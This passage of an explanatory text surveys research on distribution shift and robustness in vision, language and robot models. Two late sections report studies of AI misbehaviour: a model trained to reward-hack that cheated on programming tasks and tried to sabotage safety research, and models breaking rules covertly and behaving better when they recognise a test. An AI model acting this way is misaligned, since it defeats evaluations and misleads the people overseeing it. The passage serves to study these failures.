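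Effective robustness (ρ) is also harder to interpret. Suppose two models both score 70% on a shifted test set. One was trained on ImageNet and scores 81% on the ordinary ImageNet test. Standard models with that score usually reach 70% on the shifted set, so its ρ is 0. The other was trained on web images and scores 75% on ImageNet. Standard models with that score usually reach 63% on the shifted set, so its ρ is 7 points. The second model has the higher ρ only because it does worse on ImageNet, which it wasn't trained on.

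## Controlled experiments on what a model has learned

Two existing models can score differently for several reasons. A controlled experiment changes one factor, such as the blur in a picture or the position of an object, and keeps everything else the same. If accuracy then changes, that factor is responsible. But the experimenter chooses the change, so the result doesn't show how often similar changes occur when the model is in use.

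### Photographs with measured damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of each image. The labels stay correct, so any extra errors come from the damage.

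Some kinds of damage are harder for every model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 values. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on undamaged images, so it measures how much corruption raises the error.

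| Model | Error on undamaged images | Mean corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 has a lower corruption error than AlexNet but a higher relative corruption error. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 62%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 62/80 = 78%. But its error has risen by 38.1 points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is 104%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better overall accuracy.

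The other rows show that a network's design can also matter. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on undamaged images but fewer on damaged ones.

Much smaller changes can also alter a model's prediction. In sequences where a picture gradually changes in size, a ResNet-18's prediction changed from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time, even though no adversary had chosen the frames.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the score would then overstate a model's robustness to corruptions it was not trained on. In earlier work they cite, training on one type of blur was not enough to protect a network against other types. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to these corruptions also carries over poorly to natural changes.

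### Texture or shape

ImageNet-C measures how much accuracy a model loses, but not which features the model uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard type of image model.) One picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

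The researchers first removed texture altogether by using silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but silhouettes and drawings look so unlike the training photographs that the missing texture might not have been the reason. For the conflict pictures, a program combined the shape of one photograph with the texture of another. These pictures avoid some of the problem because they still contain full colour and texture. All four networks had classified both source photographs correctly, so failure to learn the shape's class from ordinary pictures can't explain why a network followed the texture.

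People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The table includes only answers that matched one of the two cues.

| Who or what answered | Followed the shape | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

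A substantial share of answers matched neither cue, since many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. This makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the difference between people and networks is far too large for this alone to explain.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the network's design or its training data caused the preference for texture. They made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which a program replaced each picture's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the shape, but texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed the shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict pictures. The design was the same, so the training data accounts for the change.

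Networks that can combine information only within small patches provided a test of whether classifying the stylized pictures required shape. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of stylized ones. Local texture is evidently enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn shape.

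A network trained only on stylized pictures classified 60.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for one trained on ordinary pictures. Training on both sets and then briefly on ordinary pictures raised accuracy to 76.7%. The network trained on stylized pictures withstood most kinds of distortion better than the one trained on ordinary pictures, but did worse on blurred images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training on both sets lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%.

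Training on stylized images teaches a network to prefer shape, but it also exposes the network to a wide variety of textures, and either effect could explain the gain in robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two and concluded that the variety of styles accounted for the gain, and that the preference for shape was only a by-product.

### Equal test scores, different models

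In these experiments, changing the training data changed what the network learned. Models can also differ when the data and training method are identical, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and developers usually pick it arbitrarily.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same test score. This is harmless as long as new data resemble the training data, but on different data the models may behave differently, and their test scores give no reason to prefer one over another.

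Even a simple epidemic model, with no neural network, can fit the same data in two ways that give different forecasts. An infected person infects β others per day while most people are still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, growth is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per day. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but the standard equations predict that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first version and 4.5% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the value of D from which the fitting program started determined which forecast it returned.

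They tested the same idea on images by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million other images, and trained 30 copies of it further. These copies started out identical and differed only in random choices during this final training. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

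| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The last four rows use ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The standard deviation on pixelated images is 2.4 points, so about one pair of ResNet-50s in seven would differ by five points or more, although their ordinary scores are almost identical. The ordinary scores also did not predict which copies would do better on the damaged images. The differences were much smaller on ObjectNet, so their size depends heavily on the test.

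This is consistent with the finding that accuracy often stays on the line. That finding comes from comparing models whose ordinary scores differ by tens of points. For copies with nearly the same ordinary score, the line predicts almost no difference, and the differences in the table are scatter around it.

Underspecification differs from the shortcut in the cows and camels example, where retraining would give the same faulty rule. In an underspecified task, a model that uses the right features can score as well as any other, but nothing in the training procedure selects it.

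D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage, and they were tested on images from four familiar types of camera and one new type. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared the predicted risks with how often patients actually had the disease. The results for both copies were almost the same on every familiar camera but clearly different on the new one, so a clinic using the new camera could get well-calibrated risks from one copy but not from the other. Because only 287 images came from the new camera, the study provides stronger evidence that the copies differ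 than of how much they differ.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that versions of the same language model can differ in how much they use a shortcut. They trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for a shortcut, the researchers had each version compare "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man, and repeated this for many professions. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

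One practical response is to train several copies of a model and compare them on tests designed for the intended use. This requires knowing what to test, and it cannot help if none of the copies does well.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Early experiments on shortcuts usually tested one cue in one narrow task, such as the water backgrounds in Waterbirds, a data set of bird pictures, or the metal tokens on chest X-rays in a study of pneumonia. Vision-language models answer open-ended questions about any picture, and nobody can list all the cues in their training data, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from the mistakes models make.

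Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visibly shining. For each error, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it.

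They then tested 15 models. The table shows five of them. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same sources.

| Model | Original pictures with a misleading cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
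| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original pictures, partly because Yang and colleagues chose only pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. This almost guaranteed GPT-4o a low score, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but selection affects them too. Suppose a model is right on half of the pictures whether or not the cue is there. With ten pictures in each group, it will score at least 30 points lower with the cue about 13% of the time. If three such models make independent mistakes, at least one will show a drop that large about a third of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore be harmless.

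The last column does not isolate the effect of the cue either, because the ordinary questions are different questions and may be easier. Still, o3 and o4-mini were not used to select the cases, and both lost more than 30 points. This is good evidence that misleading cues still affected strong models in spring 2025, when the newest models in the study came out. These results do not measure how often users meet such cues.

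A warning in the prompt helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for misleading features first, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16% to 42%. Further training on the generated pictures had a larger effect. Llama's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on original pictures with cues absent from this training, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Qwen 2.5, a model from Alibaba, showed the same pattern.

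Yang and colleagues suggest that models get some of their accuracy on ordinary questions from shortcuts, so penalising the shortcuts reduces it. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the most obvious answer, because that answer is usually wrong in the training pictures. A model that did this would do well on any misleading cue and badly on ordinary questions, which fits the results. Adding ordinary questions to the training made this shortcut less useful. Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions then fell only to 64.7%, and its accuracy on unseen cues was still 71.2%.

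### Robots that repeat a familiar movement

The same concern applies to models that control robots. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, on which many robot models now succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that some of these models still made the usual grasping movement after the experimenters removed the target object. Some moved almost identically when the instruction was replaced with meaningless symbols, and some reached for the object's usual position after it had been moved.

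To measure this, the experimenters defined 42 changes to the tasks. Of these, 22 are in place before the robot starts, such as a shifted camera or an obstacle in the path. The other 20 happen while the robot is working. People repeatedly reviewed videos of the altered tasks to check that each task could still be done. The table gives success rates for five of the 17 models.

| Robot model | Unchanged tasks | Changes before the start | Changes during the task |
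|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Changes during the task reduced success by 26.5 points on average across the 17 models. As the table shows, success on the unchanged tasks poorly predicted which of the strong models would handle the changes best.

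The averages combine very different results. Rewording the instruction did little harm to most models. One change to how the robot carries out its actions left 15 of the 17 models with a success rate of 5% or less, while LingBot-VA still succeeded 86.7% of the time. Anyone choosing a robot model would need the figures for the changes they expect in their workplace.

The experimenters also combined changes. π0.5 succeeded on 70.0% of attempts under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it should succeed on about 0.700 × 0.925 = 65% of attempts when both occur, but it succeeded on 12.5%. This gap suggests that testing one change at a time can badly overstate robustness, but the combination may instead make seven of the test's eight tasks nearly impossible for any model. The other four models tested on it also scored between 9% and 13%, despite their different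 designs, and 12.5% is exactly one in eight. People reviewed videos only of single changes, so their review would not have revealed this problem.

Extra training can fix some of these failures. The experimenters trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight altered tasks, then tested it on other tasks altered in the same ways. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came on tasks with obstacles in the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a shifted camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

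These results are consistent with the models having memorised movements, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that such failures do not show that memorisation caused them. A model could, for instance, detect that an object had moved and still be unable to plan a new movement. The experiments also took place in simulation, so success rates may differ on real robots.

### Familiar arithmetic questions with changed details

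A similar experiment for language models changes the details of questions that may have been in the training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates. They filled each template with new names and numbers to make 50 versions, or 5,000 questions in all. Each version required the same steps as the original, so a model that could carry out those steps should do about as well on the new versions.

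Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse. Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 points for one model from Google. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning.

Variation in scores between sets is weak evidence for this. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, chance alone gives its score on 100 questions a standard deviation of four points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Chance could therefore explain a 12-point range, though the drop in the average score might need another explanation.

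Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and examined that drop. Versions of one question are not independent, because a model that fails one version will often fail the others. Their statistical model allows for this:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bV + cγ + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question. The term u is a separate adjustment for each template, so b measures the effect of the new version after allowing for how hard the question is. The drop was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

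They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which can make the arithmetic harder. The term γ accounts for this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 has γ = 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has γ = 5.4. After they included γ, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop also stopped being significant when the researchers laid out the prompt's worked examples in any of four other ways.

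With only 100 original questions, a test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the drop is zero. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance, but eight were significant. Changed details therefore probably hurt some of these models, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that language models cannot reason. The shared decline across most models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions and larger numbers could have affected them all.

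These objections do not cover another experiment, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but does not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, the kind of error that larger numbers cannot explain. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on such questions, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause mostly did not help.

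These models are now old, and tests of newer ones in 2025 used harder problems because leading models had little room left to improve on school arithmetic. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of that loss may have occurred because the altered problems were harder, but the models also sometimes applied the old method where it no longer worked. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. That sentence more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers had searched for sentences that cause errors, so the result applies to adversarial text rather than ordinary distracting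 text.

These studies show that, in 2025, irrelevant text could still mislead models built for step-by-step reasoning. None of the studies tested a model released in 2026, so this finding may not hold for the latest models.

### Skill that serves the wrong goal

The robot experiments measured success or failure, but what a system does when it fails also matters if the system takes actions. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

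During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. This is underspecification in behaviour rather than in answers. The agent would have scored very well on an ordinary test with the coin in its usual place. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. "Goal" here describes the pattern in the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not have anything like an intention.

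Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This remedy was easy because the researchers knew which two goals the agent could have learned from the original levels. With a more complicated task, developers may not think of the alternative goal.

An agent that keeps its skills in a new situation can competently do something unwanted, which is potentially worse than the simple failure that usually results from losing them.

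### Safety training that stops at the chat window

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly, often with prompts that resemble ordinary conversation. The same models increasingly work as agents that write software or operate other programs over many steps. If their good behaviour depends on features of conversation, it may not carry over to these tasks.

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks in which cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, including attempts to sabotage AI safety research.

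Anthropic then applied standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who had run only the chat tests would have judged the safety training a success. Safety training with more varied prompts was one of the measures that worked better.

The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment shows that the gap between chat and agent tasks can exist, not how common such behaviour is in released models. It also shows that a test has to include the kind of work the model will do.

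### When a model can tell that it is under test

Even when a test includes the right kind of work, a language model may be able to detect from the artificial scenario that it is probably being tested, and it may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The clues that reveal a test are part of the input, so their absence in use is a distribution shift.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases, but in only 1% of cases that its reasoning identifies as tests. If it identifies 20% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%, close to the 10% expected in use. If it identifies 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, and the model would appear to have improved even though its rate in use was still 10%.

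In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test, rising from 2% to 20.6% of cases in one experimental training run.

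The researchers then tested whether these mentions affected behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when they altered the reasoning to mention a test more often, and more common when they removed such mentions. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore depend on the model identifying tests, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

The rise from 2% to 20.6% comes from a single experimental run and reflects only what the model wrote down. A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, or mention a test without changing what it does. The study measured behaviour in constructed scenarios, so the figures also don't show that o3 behaved worse with real users.

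## Trials of training methods meant to improve robustness

Several of the experiments above fixed a known failure by changing the training data, but developers usually want a training method that helps with shifts they haven't seen yet. Researchers have proposed many such methods and usually reported that they beat ordinary training. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same network and data and are tuned equally.

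### Ordinary training under equal conditions

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared training methods for domain generalization, in which a model learns from several domains and then has to work in another that supplied no training data. They used DomainBed, a program that runs every method under the same conditions. DomainBed has seven image data sets, each divided into domains. In one, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In another, they are the locations of wildlife cameras. The researchers held out one domain at a time, trained models on the others and tested them on the held-out domain.

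The researchers compared nine algorithms. The baseline was ordinary training on all the training domains together. The others included invariant risk minimization (IRM), group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) with each domain as a group, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Several others, such as CORAL and MMD, match features across domains. The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm on every hidden domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

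The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains for six of the nine algorithms. The columns differ in which data the researchers used to choose the final model.

| Training method | Chosen on images from the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on images from the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
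| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point in any column. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ordinary training with the best published result on four data sets, and it was 0.8 to 2.0 points more accurate. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. As they point out, the specialised methods in the earlier papers might have gained from the same improvements. The result therefore doesn't refute those papers, but it shows that a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

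Some differences on individual data sets were larger than the average differences. With the first way of choosing, Mixup beat ordinary training by 1.5 points on pictures of household and office objects, and group DRO trailed it by 7.5 points on DomainNet, the largest data set.

### Choosing a model without data from the target

Developers normally choose a model's settings using a validation set from the distribution where the model will be used. In domain generalization no such set is available, and a poor choice of settings can eliminate any improvement from the training method.

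In the cows and camels example, the background correctly predicts the animal in 95% of images from one country, 85% from the other and 10% where the model is used, while the animal's shape is correct in 80% of images everywhere. On validation images from both countries, a model that relies on background scores 90% and one that relies on shape scores 80%, so a developer would pick the background model. Leaving out one country at a time for validation gives the same average scores. Only validation images from the place of use would favour the shape model.

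DomainBed tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the answer differently in each domain. IRM produced better models than ordinary training, but testing on images from the training domains did not identify them. When models were chosen on those images, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When models were chosen on images from the domain held out of training, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%.

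Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third way of choosing settings an "oracle" and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because it uses labelled data that the developer is not supposed to have. They argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. Each rule for choosing settings, like each training method, assumes something about the target domain that the training data cannot confirm.

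### Criticism of the protocol

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, object that DomainBed's networks had already been trained on images like those in the hidden domain. Most started from weights pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many hidden domains also consist of photographs. To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the network, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and so depends more on pretraining. On the household and office objects, linear probing scored 67.9% and full fine-tuning 65.5%. With a network pretrained on images without labels, linear probing scored 43.4% and full fine-tuning 57.3%. Much of the accuracy of the ImageNet-pretrained network therefore came from ImageNet's labels rather than from the training domains.

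They also suspected that researchers might tune a method to one hidden domain, perhaps by narrowing the range of settings in advance. So they reran ten methods with networks pretrained without labels and, on the two largest data sets, tested each model on two hidden domains. With ResNet-50, the method RSC rose from seventh place to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. With the vision transformer, a newer type of network, the methods in second to seventh place were within 0.4 points of one another, so their order means little.

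SWAD came first in every ranking. It averages a network's weights over many training steps, which tends to produce a network whose performance changes little when its weights change slightly. SWAD beat ordinary training by 3.3 points with both kinds of ResNet-50 pretraining and by 2.0 points with the vision transformer. For the original ranking, Yu and colleagues took SWAD's score from its developers. DomainBed's first version did not include SWAD, so its finding about eight rival methods does not show that no method can beat ordinary training.

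Pretraining makes the comparison unfair if the purpose is to study what a method learns from the training domains, because that requires excluding other sources of knowledge. But a developer who wants an accurate model has no reason to exclude useful pretraining.

### Progress with several kinds of input

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks on six data sets and compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods. The table includes two of these methods, MOOSA and MBCD, along with a model trained on the target domain.

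| Task and inputs | Ordinary training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon figures, from video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

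Dong and colleagues call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That is fair for the one-point gain on sentiment, but not for the eight-point gain on motor faults or the gains of four to six points that the best methods made in the kitchens. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, and a method can lead on one task but fall behind ordinary training on another, as MBCD did. But MOOSA, which also trains the network to predict one kind of input from another, had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten combinations of task and inputs that had several training domains. So did CMRF and JAT. The ten results are not independent because they share data, but they are better evidence of progress than DomainBed found for images.

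The last column shows how much room for improvement remains. Pretraining on web data closed most of the gap in one case, the actions by people, animals and cartoon figures, where a large CLIP model with no training on the task scored 91.1%. The same model scored only 33.0% in the kitchens, far below what ordinary training achieved.

### Rare groups in the training data

In domain generalization, the target is a new domain. Methods that use group labels do much better when the target instead contains the same groups as the training data in different proportions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds data set to study this second kind of shift in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, which gives four groups. Most birds in the training set appear on the matching background,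 and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The test set has 5,794 images and a different balance of groups, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Reports of average accuracy therefore need to state which mix they use. Sagawa and colleagues report both the average for the training mix and the accuracy on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested ordinary training and group DRO with three levels of regularization, or measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two such measures are a strong penalty on large weights and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

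| Regularization | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The problem is hard to see in the average accuracy because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training mix. Misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

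With standard regularization, both methods classified every training image correctly, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve. It still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group in a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities.

Regularization alone lowered accuracy on the small group. A regularized network cannot fit every image, and ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so the network fitted the large groups rather than the small one. Group DRO prevents this by concentrating on the group with the highest loss, while regularization keeps the network from memorising the small group's 56 images. Together they raised accuracy on the worst group to about 85%, with little loss of average accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% with the weight penalty and 88.3% with early stopping.

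Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong weight penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. The largest group has about 3,500 images, and the amount added for the smallest group is about eight times as large, so training gives the smallest group more weight.

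Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) got results competitive with more elaborate methods by simply balancing the groups, either by discarding images from the larger ones or by giving the smaller ones more weight. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves only 224 images, 56 in each of four groups. Reweighting keeps all the data, but like group DRO, it loses its effect once the network fits every example. As Yu and colleagues point out, the same work found that choosing models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy, so group labels matter for the validation set as well.

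Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a network trained in the ordinary way and retrained only its last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group of the Waterbirds dataset rose to about 93%. The network must therefore have already learned to tell the birds apart, even though its original last layer gave too much weight to the background. This is encouraging for developers who discover late that a network relies on a shortcut, because they can correct it without retraining the whole network.

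All of these methods need some labelled examples from the rare group. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed the waterbirds on land from the labelled training data and tested on that group. Ordinary training scored 48.4% and group DRO scored 61.4%. Group DRO scored 90.6% when it also trained on labelled images of the group.

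Kim and colleagues then gave their own method the 56 missing images without labels. The method trains several classifiers on random parts of the labelled data and optimizes for the worst-case mixture of their answers. It scored 87.3%, or 83.3% when they chose its settings without target labels. But every target image showed a waterbird, so a model could also raise this score by labelling more images "waterbird", including those of landbirds.

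### Damage from fine-tuning

Retraining the last layer works because the features underneath are already good. Changing those features can lower out-of-distribution accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten shifts, starting from well-pretrained networks. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution, compared with 83% for linear probing, but only 59% out-of-distribution, compared with 66% for linear probing.

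In a small example, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. Pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1. In the new training data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing leaves this feature unchanged and learns the multiplier 1, so it gives the right answer for every input, even when x₂ is not 0.

Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and changes the multiplier and the feature together. With very small steps, it ends with the feature 1.27x₁ + x₂ and the multiplier 0.79, so the model's answer is x₁ + 0.79x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but is 21% too low for an input with only x₂. Because x₂ is absent from the training data, training increased the feature's x₁ coefficient and left its x₂ coefficient unchanged, and the final multiplier is right only for x₁. Kumar and colleagues prove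 that a similar distortion occurs in larger linear networks and that stopping early does not avoid it.

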